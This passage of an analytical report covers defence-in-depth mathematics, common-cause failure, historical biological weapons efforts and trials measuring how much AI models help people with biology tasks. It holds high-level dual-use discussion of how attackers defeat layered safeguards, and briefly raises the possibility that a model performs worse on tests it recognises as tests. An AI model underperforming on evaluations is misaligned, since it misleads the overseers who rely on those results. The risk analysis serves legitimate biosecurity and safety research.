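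Detection can make an attacker's chance of success fall exponentially with the number of layers again. If defenders have a chance d of noticing each failed try, Lohn puts the attacker's chance of going unnoticed throughout at (1 − d) raised to the power n(1 − p)/p, where n is the number of layers and p is the chance that a try passes a layer. Lohn works through a case with 100,000 attackers, a 5% pass probability and 5% detection. With fifteen layers, the formula gives about a 4.4% chance that at least one attacker succeeds. Losing five of those layers raises the chance to 99.7%.

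However, the formula underestimates the attacker's chance of getting through unnoticed. It uses the average number of failed tries, but the attackers who get through unnoticed are mostly the lucky ones who needed far fewer. On each try, an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking the layer and a 4.75% chance of failing and alerting the defenders. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The attacker therefore has a 51% chance of breaking each layer unnoticed. The chance of breaking all fifteen this way is about 1 in 22,000, whereas the formula gives 1 in 2.2 million.

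| Layers | Breach chance by Lohn's formula | Breach chance when luck varies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 15 | 4.4% | 99% |
| 22 | 0.005% | 4% |

Lohn's general point still holds after the correction, because each added layer still roughly halves an attacker's chance of success. But the defender in this example needs 22 layers to reach the safety that the formula gives for 15, and very few real defences have that many, even counting weak ones.

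The model also assumes that defenders who notice an attacker will learn from their records which layers are broken, and repair them all. A returning attacker then has to start again, and would need about 22,000 campaigns on average to get through fifteen layers. If the defenders remove the attacker but repair nothing, each campaign picks up where the last one stopped. The attacker then gets through all fifteen layers after about 285 failed tries, and is caught about 14 times along the way.

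Attackers who tell each other which layers they have broken would do similar damage. Lohn assumes they won't share this widely, for fear that defenders are listening. Repairing a flaw after one attack may stop other attackers who had found the same flaw, an advantage for defenders that the model also leaves out.

Repairs have to be quick as well. In an earlier paper, Lohn considers many attackers breaking the same set of layers while the defenders race to fix them. The defenders need more layers than the number of attackers multiplied by the repair time and divided by the breaking time. If a layer takes ten days to repair and five to break, three layers are enough against one attacker, but a hundred attackers require more than 200. Lohn calls this kind of "whack-a-mole" untenable for organisations that face many threats.

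Lohn took a much more pessimistic view in a December 2025 op-ed for *The National Interest*. CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises the op-ed as warning that defence in depth was breaking down against adaptive attackers working at large scale. The May 2026 version of Lohn's paper still reaches the optimistic conclusion. Both views are consistent with the mathematics, because defenders with many layers that they repair have the advantage, but those with few layers have little reason for confidence.

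### One cause, many failures

Common-cause failure, even from a rare cause, means that multiplying the layers' failure rates underestimates how often they all fail together. Suppose each layer fails 10% of the time, and one of those ten percentage points comes from power cuts that disable every layer at once. All the layers then fail together at least 1% of the time, however many there are.

| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the power cut |
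|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 1% |

If every layer depends on the same power supply, and that supply has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all the layers fail together is at least 1%, however many the defender adds. After the second or third layer, the money would be better spent on a backup generator. The 1% figure covers only accidental failures, but if an attacker can cut the power deliberately, the chance that all the layers fail is at least the chance that the attacker succeeds.

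*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses records from American nuclear power plants to estimate how often equipment fails together. By its estimate, when at least one of a pair of motor-driven pumps fails to start, both fail in about 1.1% of cases. If each pump fails once in a thousand starts, that makes double failures about twenty times as common as the one in a million expected if the pumps failed independently. The share is higher, about 3.5%, for failures caused by the environment, such as heat, vibration or debris. Common-cause failures of all kinds fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020, so the problem doesn't seem hopeless, at least where nobody is causing the failures deliberately.

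People also make the same mistakes without talking to each other. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same program, which decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs failed on the same test cases far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several companies, working in three programming languages. Two or more of the 48 accepted programs failed together on 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

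Ron and colleagues also combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer. This cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of the possible trios had none. Trios of independent programs with the same average failure rate would have averaged fewer than one failure. So redundancy was well worth having, but it removed only about two-thirds of the failures, whereas under the product rule it would have removed nearly all of them.

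Defenders who use AI models as safeguards have a particular reason to worry about layers failing together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which examines software that AI builds, defends and tests, describes defence in depth as relying on the independence of its layers. It cites evidence that the errors of different AI models become more correlated as the models become more capable. A company that replaces two mediocre screening models with two excellent ones may get fewer failures from each, but a larger share of those failures may coincide.

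The number of layers on a list can also be misleading because some of them may do nothing against a particular threat. In an illustrative calculation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a company pays for four layers, but three are AI screening and do nothing about users who request documents they have no right to see. Only the fourth, access control on the documents themselves, stops these requests, so the company has one layer against that threat.

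*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the same reasoning to techniques for preventing AI systems from causing harm. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, and 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compare seven techniques with seven possible reasons for failure and tentatively conclude that many of the reasons are shared across techniques. One nontechnical reason is that safety costs money and reduces performance, and a developer unwilling to accept this may skip several techniques at once. Dung and Mai would often prioritise research on a technique that fails for different reasons from the rest over research on a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

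### Objections to layering

Counting layers is a poor way to judge a defence because, as critics of layering point out, a capable attacker can get through any number of weak layers with hardly more effort than one. Ten bicycle locks of the same make won't stop someone with bolt cutters. This is an argument for using different kinds of lock, though the experiment with coding agents suggests that even quite strongly correlated layers are useful. Weak locks may also delay a thief. Cutting ten of them in a busy street takes longer than cutting one, which matters if a passer-by might call the police.

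Layers also add complexity, which can make a system less safe. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American experts wanted more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that more guards might produce less security. He gave three reasons: an addition can create a new way for everything to fail (common-mode error), each guard leaves the work to the others (social shirking), and people who feel safer take more risks (overcompensation). Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of these three reasons.

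A simple calculation shows how the first of these could happen. If each guard has a 0.1% chance of secretly working for the thieves, a force of 50 has about a 5% chance of including at least one such guard. Sagan accepted that the argument is a reason to think carefully about numbers, not proof that extra guards are useless. How much harm an extra layer can do depends on what it has access to. A guard with keys to the vault can open it for the thieves, but a broken alarm doesn't unlock it. Layers also get in the way of honest people. In the calculation from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, two screening layers wrongly block about 5% of legitimate requests, which is a real drawback and tempts people to switch the layers off.

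The hardest objection to answer is that the money might do more good if it all went into one strong layer. Lohn's earlier paper treats this as a choice between buying a few strong layers and many weak ones on a fixed budget. Suppose that halving a layer's chance of failure doubles its price, which is a simplified version of Lohn's assumption. The price of one layer that fails 5% of the time would then buy seven layers that each fail 35% of the time. If the seven are independent, they all fail together only 0.06% of the time, so the single strong layer fails nearly 80 times as often. The weak layers lose this advantage if the failure of one raises each of the others' chance of failure from 35% to about 72%.

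Evidence from software gives some support to spreading the money across several layers. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) report in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* that in the known experiments, systems built from diverse versions were "on average" more reliable than a single version. Also, if the designers of a single strong layer overlook a flaw, there is no other layer to stop a threat that exploits it.

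But the single strong layer works better if attackers can keep their progress. On average, they would fail 19 times before breaking it, compared with 13 times before breaking all seven weak layers one by one. The critics are therefore right about attackers who can easily try again and build on what they have already broken, but spreading the money works better against attackers who have to get everything right in one attempt.

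### What has to be true for layers to hold

The layers have to fail for different reasons, because adding more layers can't remove the risk from an event that would defeat them all. Defenders can look for shared causes by asking what single event would defeat each pair of layers, such as a power cut, a corrupt manager or a flaw in a component that both use.

Defence in depth also needs some layers that are not tied to steps technology could remove. If a technology makes four steps unnecessary, the safeguards tied to those steps all fail at once from this common cause. This can happen even when the safeguards belong to different agencies, work on different principles and pass every test of independence.

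Detection has to lead to repair, or attackers will keep what they have gained and need only a little more each time. In a physical plot, repair might mean changing the codes, replacing a guard who took a bribe or recovering stolen material. An arrest ends one attacker's campaign, but it doesn't repair the defences that the attacker's friends already know how to get past.

Attempts have to be limited, because even a small chance of success adds up over many attempts. With the fifteen coin-toss layers, 50 attackers have about a 0.2% chance of at least one success, while 100,000 have about a 95% chance. Cost and difficulty used to limit attempts without defenders having to act. If technology makes attempts cheap and easy, defenders have to set the limits, as a bank does when its machine keeps a card after three wrong PINs.

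At least one layer should be one that effort alone does not wear down, because in the learning model an attacker who keeps trying will eventually break every layer. Such a layer might require a secret, another person's consent or a material that exists only under guard. Suppose it requires a secret, and each guess has a one in a billion chance of being right. With the same 5% chance of detection on each try, this layer alone would keep the risk from 100,000 attackers to about 0.2%, which is lower than with 22 of the coin-toss layers. It still needs detection, because an attacker who could keep guessing unnoticed would find the secret after about a billion tries.

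## The historical record of attacks that needed many steps

Models of chains and layers require the probability of passing each step or layer, and hardly anyone has measured these probabilities for a real plan. The nearest substitute is the record of past attempts. Biological weapons are a useful case because several governments and one wealthy terrorist group worked on them for years, long before AI could have helped, and most achieved little.

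### Why well-funded programmes failed

*Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) makes the fullest argument that long chains of steps protected people. She and a colleague interviewed former scientists, technicians and managers from the American and Soviet bioweapons programmes. She concluded that success required more than information and experts, because it also depended on how a programme organised its work, who managed it and whether its people could learn from one another. She later expanded the argument into a book that compares these two large programmes with the smaller, secret programmes of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

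Much of her case rests on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to convey in writing. In Hear This Idea's interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she gives an example from laser research. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported measurements of sapphire so good that Western scientists suspected them of making the numbers up. The physicists hung the sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union collapsed, one of them visited a British laboratory and showed that the method worked when the thread was greased with oil from human skin instead of animal grease. Even after seeing it done, the British scientists needed about a year to match the results.

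Weapons makers had the same trouble on a larger scale. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet institute that designed a weapon and sent another site extensive instructions and samples. The second site could not make the weapon until scientists from the first came to work with its staff, and adapting the process to local conditions then took three more years. Some of the missing knowledge was shared among team members rather than held by any one person. Such knowledge can disappear when a team breaks up, so hiring one of its scientists may bring only part of what the team knew.

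The stages also had to fit together. Each required different expertise, and work that had succeeded at one stage could fail at the next, as it did in both the American and the Soviet programmes. Asking a different specialist for the probability of passing each step and multiplying the answers would leave out this risk, and so would probably overestimate the attacker's chances.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that even veterans could forget how much work was involved. A former Soviet weapons scientist told her that terrorists could easily do it. When she asked him to go through the whole process, he thought of something else they would need to know at each stage, and he ended by admitting that it was not so simple. American veterans reacted in the same way. She may have nudged them a little, but the exercise is a good reason to be wary of quick answers from experts, who tend to forget the steps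 they find easy.

Secrecy made these problems worse. A covert programme keeps its people apart so that none of them can give away much, which also stops them from solving each other's problems. It also chooses staff for loyalty. Iraq replaced competent scientists with party loyalists, and in South Africa a dentist ran one of the facilities. The prospect of an inspection could make a programme halt work, move equipment or destroy documents.

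A safeguard can therefore raise a barrier. The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons, has no inspectors, but it drove programmes underground, which made them worse at science. The product formula omits this protection if it treats barriers and safeguards as separate numbers. The protection also depends on attackers needing colleagues, since someone working alone has no team to split up and nobody whose loyalty is in doubt.

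*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) contains reviews of the book and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's reply. The political scientist Jacques Hymans complained that she never says clearly what counts as success. Armies want a weapon with predictable effects that spares their own troops, but a programme can fall short of that and still be able to kill a great many people. Hymans pointed to an accidental leak from a Soviet plant in 1979, which might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that an accident is not a weapon, and that by success she meant a working weapon able to cause mass casualties when delivered. By that definition, the two superpowers succeeded and the three smaller programmes failed. Her reply makes the definition clear, but some of the worry remains because a terrorist group may be content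 with much less than an army.

Hymans also asked how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its organisation was as bad as she says. She answers that some directors and politicians managed to work around the system. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any success or failure can then be explained by how well the programme was managed.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum is the only terrorist group among her cases. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, writes that it had impressive resources, dedicated people and strong motivation but failed to make a biological weapon capable of causing mass casualties. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its programme the most extensive uncovered outside a state. The cult attempted several biological attacks in the early 1990s. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, these attempts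 injured nobody, and nobody noticed the first ones.

The organisational causes resemble those in Iraq and South Africa. Aum's leaders chose people for their devotion, and most of them had almost no relevant training. Fear and violence influenced decisions about research. When the cult moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons, it lost some of the practical skill it had built up. When one project failed, it turned to another that needed different skills, so most of what its members had learned was of little use. The leader, Shoko Asahara, eventually speculated that Americans described such weapons as easy to make in order to trick terrorists into wasting their time.

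Bleek found that repeated failure did not deter the cult Aum Shinrikyo. But unlike the attackers in Lohn's learning model, Aum kept losing the progress it had made, and the police did little to cause those losses.

We cannot tell from Aum's failure which of its problems mattered most. The cult had poor organisation and little relevant expertise, and either might have been enough to stop it. The interviewer on Hear This Idea worried that the next group might simply have a better manager. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that secrecy pushes even competent people towards the same mistakes. She also conceded that Aum, with its money and stable surroundings, operated more like a state than most terrorist groups do. Groups in hiding or at war would presumably find the work harder.

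The number of steps needed for a biological attack stopped Aum's attempts at one, but the cult still released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. An attacker who gives up on a difficult plan may switch to an easier one, so a count of failed biological attacks overstates how much the difficulty protected the public.

### The 2001 letters

In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and members of Congress. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, having concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Federal Times' *FBI closes file on anthrax mailings; says Ivins acted alone* (2010) quotes the official summary, which relied partly on the hours Ivins had spent alone in the laboratory shortly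 before the letters could have been posted.

If the conclusion is right, most of the steps were complete before the plan began. The Army had supplied the training, the workplace, the material and a legitimate reason to be near it. At a seminar held by NTI, an American security organisation, the psychiatrist Ronald Schouten defined insider threats by this "authorized access to an organization's resources". An insider also avoids the safeguards on steps the employer has already completed, such as checks on who buys material.

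The attribution has had serious critics. At the FBI's request, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the scientific evidence. *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (National Academies, 2011) reports the committee's conclusion that the science could not definitively establish where the material came from. Genetic similarities were consistent with the FBI's view that it derived from a flask at the Army laboratory, but the investigators had not fully explored other explanations, and the data did not rule out other sources. The flask was not the immediate source in any case, so whoever sent the letters still had further work to do. The committee saw no classified evidence and took no position on anyone's guilt.

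The Justice Department replied that the case had never relied on science alone, and cited more than 10,000 witness interviews. No court tested that evidence, because Ivins died by suicide in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that he had denied involvement and that his family and some friends still insisted he was innocent. Investigators had earlier tried to build a case against a different scientist.

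### What the comparison can show

Aum had money, followers and years of work, but its biological attacks hurt nobody. According to the FBI, one person with a laboratory job killed five people with the anthrax letters. This fits the idea that the number of steps an attacker has left matters more than the attacker's resources. But the insider was also a career specialist, while Aum's people were close to amateurs, and under the hardest-step model that difference in skill alone might explain the results. Their aims may also have differed. Aum wanted mass casualties, while the letters did far less harm than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's definition of a weapon requires.

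The comparison also depends on who sent the letters. It changes little if the sender was a different insider, but if it was an outsider, then someone completed the long chain of steps, and the letters are evidence against the idea that a long chain protects against attacks.

According to Bleek, these are the only two known non-state efforts of their kind. If each counts as one attempt, and the one that caused deaths counts as a success, the record is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The two cases are therefore more useful for illustrating how an attack can fail or succeed than for estimating how often attacks succeed.

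They do justify some attention to insiders. In *Lessons not learned*, Culp complains that a later debate about publishing risky virus research concentrated on terrorists and ignored the scientists themselves. Culp wants microbiologists to face the kind of scrutiny that people working with nuclear weapons do, which would be an untied safeguard.

### Why such attacks are rare

Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, and they gave two main reasons for the short list of attacks. Biological weapons are hard to make, and they are also bad weapons. An attacker can't time or aim a virus, or easily protect their own side without giving the plan away. A gun or a bomb is cheaper and more predictable for almost any real purpose. Olvera counts only one bioterrorist attack since the 1980s that killed anyone,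 the 2001 anthrax letters.

The balance between the two reasons matters because making an attack easier changes little if most of the people who could carry it out don't want to, but is dangerous if many people want to and can't. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how many people are already capable, and experts disagree widely about that. Olvera asked two of them how many Americans could carry out one kind of biological misuse. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities alone, with more in industry. The other estimated 40 to 70. They differed mainly over how hard one technical step is and whether colleagues would notice.

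None of the attacks that Olvera lists was of the kind the two experts considered, but how low a rate this implies depends on how many people were capable of such an attack. A statistical rule of thumb is that if an event has never happened in n trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n. If 10,000 people have been capable for 25 years, there have been 250,000 person-years without an attack, so the yearly chance that a capable person attacks is probably below 1 in 83,000. If only 50 people were capable, there have been 1,250 person-years, and the chance could be as high as 1 in 400.

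Suppose that technology makes 10,000 people capable of an attack. On the first estimate, the upper limit stays at about one attack every eight years. On the second, the same clean record is compatible with as many as 24 attacks a year. These limits are not forecasts, and they assume that the newly capable people are as inclined to attack as those who were already capable. But they show that a record without attacks is much less reassuring if attacks were prevented by their difficulty.

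The public record is also incomplete. CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) cites Jeff Alstott, a former National Security Council official, who told the US Senate in September 2023 that the classified record held "fairly recent close-ish calls" in which non-state actors had tried to use biological weapons on a strategic scale. Hidden failures mean that attempts succeed less often than the known cases suggest, which is some evidence that needing many steps helps to prevent attacks. They also mean that more people want to carry out such attacks than the public record shows.

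### A record made under old barriers

CNAS describes two camps. One points to the difficulty of the whole process and to decades of warnings without a major attack. The other points to barriers that seem to be falling. If the second camp is right, the first camp's evidence is much weaker, because it comes from a time when those barriers were still in place.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that since the 1980s people have claimed that one technology after another would let untrained people make biological weapons. She argues that tools solve some problems but create others that only experienced users can solve. Iraq and Libya both acquired centrifuges for enriching uranium, and inspectors later found equipment still in its crates because nobody knew how to use it. In her view, AI's instructions add to the explicit information available, and a novice can't tell when they are wrong. Her point about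 novices weakens as the instructions improve. Her claim about hands-on skill is stronger, and trials with people can test it directly.

Her own account suggests that the old record would go out of date fastest if fewer people could do the work. If organisation caused most of the failures, reducing the number of people needed matters more than improving the instructions, because a small group has less to coordinate and hide. Olvera thinks AI has not yet changed the calculation much, but grants that it can help with planning and coordination, and that automated laboratories could reduce the competence needed. Olvera adds that the same help with planning also makes bombs and cyberattacks easier, so biological weapons may remain the worse choice. That is some comfort about people with ordinary goals, but less about the few in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, who may not mind using a weapon that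 nobody can control.

One of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's reviewers, Alexander Montgomery, wondered whether governments should let would-be attackers waste their efforts on weapons that are so hard to make. She rejected the idea, writing that others had tried that strategy and it had failed badly because "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another".

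## Trials that measure how much AI helps people

To find out how far AI lowers these barriers, researchers set two groups the same task, let one group use AI, and compare the results. They call the improvement that comes from AI "uplift". Both groups can usually search the internet, so these trials measure how much AI adds to what people can do with a search engine. The task may be planning, which produces a written document, or hands-on laboratory work.

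### Early trials

In 2023, the American research institute RAND ran an exercise in which some participants planned a biological attack with the help of AI and others with only the internet. According to Anterola and colleagues, the results, published in 2024, showed no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. Any difference was small enough to be due to chance, but this doesn't prove that AI had no effect. The models were much weaker than today's and sometimes refused to help.

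By 2025, planning trials were giving different results. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several trials by the company, which makes the Claude models. Participants had up to two days to write a plan, which biodefence experts then graded. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had far fewer critical failures. Anthropic attributes the difference from RAND's result to better models. It had also removed the model's safeguards for the trials, so participants didn't face refusals, which may explain part of the difference.

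In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial with eight people and fairly basic tasks. It found no sign of uplift from AI, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many people think, or the tasks may have been too easy to test it. The trial was too small to settle which explanation was right, and Anthropic helped to pay for a much larger one.

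### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, an American nonprofit, ran that trial between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five laboratory tasks, three of which made up the "core" sequence.

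The organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and told the participants what to achieve, but not how. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, but couldn't ask anyone for help. The researchers who judged their work didn't know which group it came from. The AI group could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

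Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making novices much less likely to succeed or more than doubling their chances. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that most forecasters had expected AI to make a clear difference.

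The trial was too small for such a difficult sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that they estimate the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group. The trial found no significant difference, but this does not show that AI gave no uplift.

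AI did seem to help with parts of the work. On one of the core tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. The AI group also completed this task about six days sooner on average. These results are the most favourable of several comparisons, so they need some caution, but they fit the rest of the data. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

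The 21 wins out of 22 are less impressive than they sound, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. If AI merely gets more people started, the AI group can be ahead at every later step. Getting more people started still matters, but it is different from helping them at each step separately.

The product formula helps explain how people could do better at one task without doing better overall. Suppose success at the three core tasks is unrelated, and AI raises success at one of them from 55% to 69% without affecting the other two. Overall completion then rises from 6.6% to 8.2%, which is about one extra person in a group of 77, too small a difference for a trial of that size to detect. If the same few able people pass every task, as in the hardest-step model, there might be no extra person at all.

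In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks. They estimate that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They call this modest, which is true for a single task, but if it held at each of three unrelated tasks, the chance of completing all three would almost triple. The trial's direct comparison showed no sign of such a gain, though it couldn't rule out one nearly as large.

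Even the full core sequence was easier than a real chain. The organisers had set up the laboratory and bought the materials, and participants did the tasks separately, so they didn't have to make the product of one task work in the next. The historical programmes often failed in going from one step to the next. But a determined person would have more than eight weeks and could study in the evenings, which the trial did not allow.

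### The same models on written tests

By then, AI models had become very good at answering questions about the same kind of work. The Virology Capabilities Test, designed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks about practical problems in the laboratory, often with images. In its hardest version, each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no false ones. Specialists average 22.1%. Anthropic reports 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. Participants in the Active Site trial could use Opus 4.1 only in the trial's last week.

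A researcher who worked on the Active Site trial writes in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on questions of this sort in their own specialties. The novices in the trial could use o3 from the first day, yet they completed the core tasks no more often than people with a search engine.

AI does help novices with written tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested ten people from non-scientific backgrounds on written questions and 47 people with programming skills on computer tasks. With AI, the novices were about four times as accurate as without it, and on some tests they beat experts. But they often did worse than the AI alone, so they either failed to get its best answers or overruled them.

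Hong and colleagues think the form of the tests explains some of the gap. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant facts. A novice whose experiment has failed has to notice that something is wrong, decide which details matter, ask a question, and judge whether the answer makes sense. In a written test, the experts have already done most of these steps for the model.

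The comparison group partly explains why an AI model can score far higher than a specialist on a test of knowledge and still help novices little in a trial. If four in five novices can already find a piece of information online, giving it to all of them multiplies the success rate at that step by only 1.25. The model may then add little to their chance of completing the whole chain of steps, because most of them fail for reasons other than lack of knowledge.

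### Trained people with newer models

Anthropic's planning trials test newer models with better-trained users. In the main series, biologists with PhD-level training write a detailed plan for a difficult laboratory procedure. Graders score the plan and check it for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would probably make the procedure fail. Anthropic said in advance that it would see an important sign of growing capability if the group using AI averaged either more than twice the internet-only group's score or fewer than 4.5 critical failures.

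People using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as much as their control group. People using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as much as theirs, just short of the threshold, and averaged 5.8 critical failures. The Opus 4.5 trial lasted four days instead of two, which probably helped both groups. Dividing the AI groups' scores by the uplift suggests that the control group's average rose from about 0.27 to 0.34. The AI group's score rose by about a third between the two trials, but its advantage over the control group grew by only 8%.

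In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report published with the model, in February 2026), Anthropic reported that the average score had fallen to 0.52, from 0.61 for Opus 4.5, and that critical failures had risen from 5.6 to 6.6. The Opus 4.6 group had three days, one fewer than the Opus 4.5 group. Anterola and colleagues point out that the trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the near miss and the dip may both be noise. They also raise the possibility that a model performs worse on a test when it recognises it as one. The score for Opus 4.5 also changed between the two system cards, from 0.668 to 0.61, a difference about two-thirds the size of the dip.

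Anthropic also tightened its threshold in February, from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8, saying that the lower number better reflected how hard it is to turn a plan into physical work. Two months later, it reported that 12 people using Claude Mythos Preview had averaged 4.3 critical failures, which would have crossed the old threshold but was far from meeting the new one. Nobody produced a complete plan, and the best attempt had two critical failures.

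The old threshold was a poor guide to whether a plan would work, though it looks bad that the company moved it shortly before a result that would have crossed it. If the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, the average number of failures would imply these chances of writing a plan with none:

| | Average critical failures | Implied chance of a plan with none |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.4 | 1 in 82,000 |
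| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 | 1 in 820 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 | 1 in 140 |
| Anthropic's old threshold | 4.5 | 1 in 180 |
| Anthropic's new threshold | 1.8 | 1 in 7 |

Every plan so far has failed, but the table gives a reason not to take too much comfort from that. Between Opus 4 and Mythos Preview, the average number of failures roughly halved, while the implied chance of a flawless plan rose about 600-fold. When a task has many steps, the chance of success can stay close to zero through years of steady improvement and then rise quickly. The implied chances are not estimates of real success rates. The true chances are lower if some failures are much harder to avoid than others, and higher if a few able people avoid most of them. Someone would also still have to carry out a flawless plan.

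Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five plans without a human participant. These plans averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the plans by PhD-level biologists using the same model. Five plans are too few to establish a difference, but the result suggests that the biologists added little to the written plans.

In a second series of trials, participants had to come up with original ideas instead of a known procedure. Twenty people with PhDs in molecular biology took part in the trial of Opus 4.6, and the AI group scored about twice as high as the control group. The graders did not generally consider any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Ten people attempted a similar planning task with Mythos Preview, and the graders found the results much like those from earlier models.

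In a June 2026 exercise in defensive planning, Anthropic paired each of six biologists with someone skilled at using AI and asked the teams to design a way to protect a crop from disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, and all the teams used Claude Mythos 5. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat every specialist team on scientific quality and feasibility. The teams did the work in 16 hours, and graders thought work of this kind would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

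Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but with only six teams, a moderate advantage could easily have gone unseen. If specialist knowledge made no difference, non-specialists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. The trial also had no group without AI, so we don't know how far ahead the specialists would normally have been. In a separate trial, five teams of non-experts using the same model reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of a planning task, but every plan had critical gaps.

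### Is a bottleneck holding?

We would expect large gains on knowledge but small or uncertain gains on the whole chain of steps if AI had made several steps easier without easing the bottleneck. Anterola and colleagues interpret the evidence in roughly this way. They add that the physical and hands-on barriers that now limit success are not permanent, because laboratory automation and specialised design tools may erode them.

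The Active Site trial supports this reading up to a point. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations convey some practical skills better than text, which fits the historical case for tacit knowledge. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants using AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced it would have helped.

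But hands-on skill explained only part of the difficulty. The researchers had expected the task on which AI helped most to be hard because it needed such skill, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. On another task, the problem was the information. The models often got technical details wrong, so people with AI were no more likely than the others to request the right materials, although they made their first requests sooner.

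How long the bottleneck lasts depends partly on why novices fail. If they lack hands-on skill, a more knowledgeable model may not help them much. If the model gives them wrong details, the next model may well get those details right, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology models released since the trial make fewer errors of this kind. The trial found both problems, but it is hard to say how much each contributed because participants chose which tasks to work on and had to pass some before attempting others.

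### Do the trials lag behind?

Alternatively, the trials may be out of date and underestimate what AI can do. All the models in the Active Site trial are now several generations old. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% in June 2026, compared with 43% for Claude Opus 4.1, the newest Claude model in the trial. According to METR, four new frontier models came out during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, whereas a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run in between.

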